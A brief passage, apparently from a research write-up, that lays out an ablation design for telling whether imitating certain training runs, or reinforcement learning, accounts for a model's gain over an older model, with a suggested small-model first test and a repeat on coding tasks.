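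If the copy that only imitated the runs beat the older model and the copy without them did not, the runs would explain the improvement. If both copies with reinforcement learning beat the older model by the same margin, the runs would have added nothing to the final score. A small model would be enough for a first test, as it was for Ma and colleagues. Repeating the cycle on coding tasks would show whether the gains continue.
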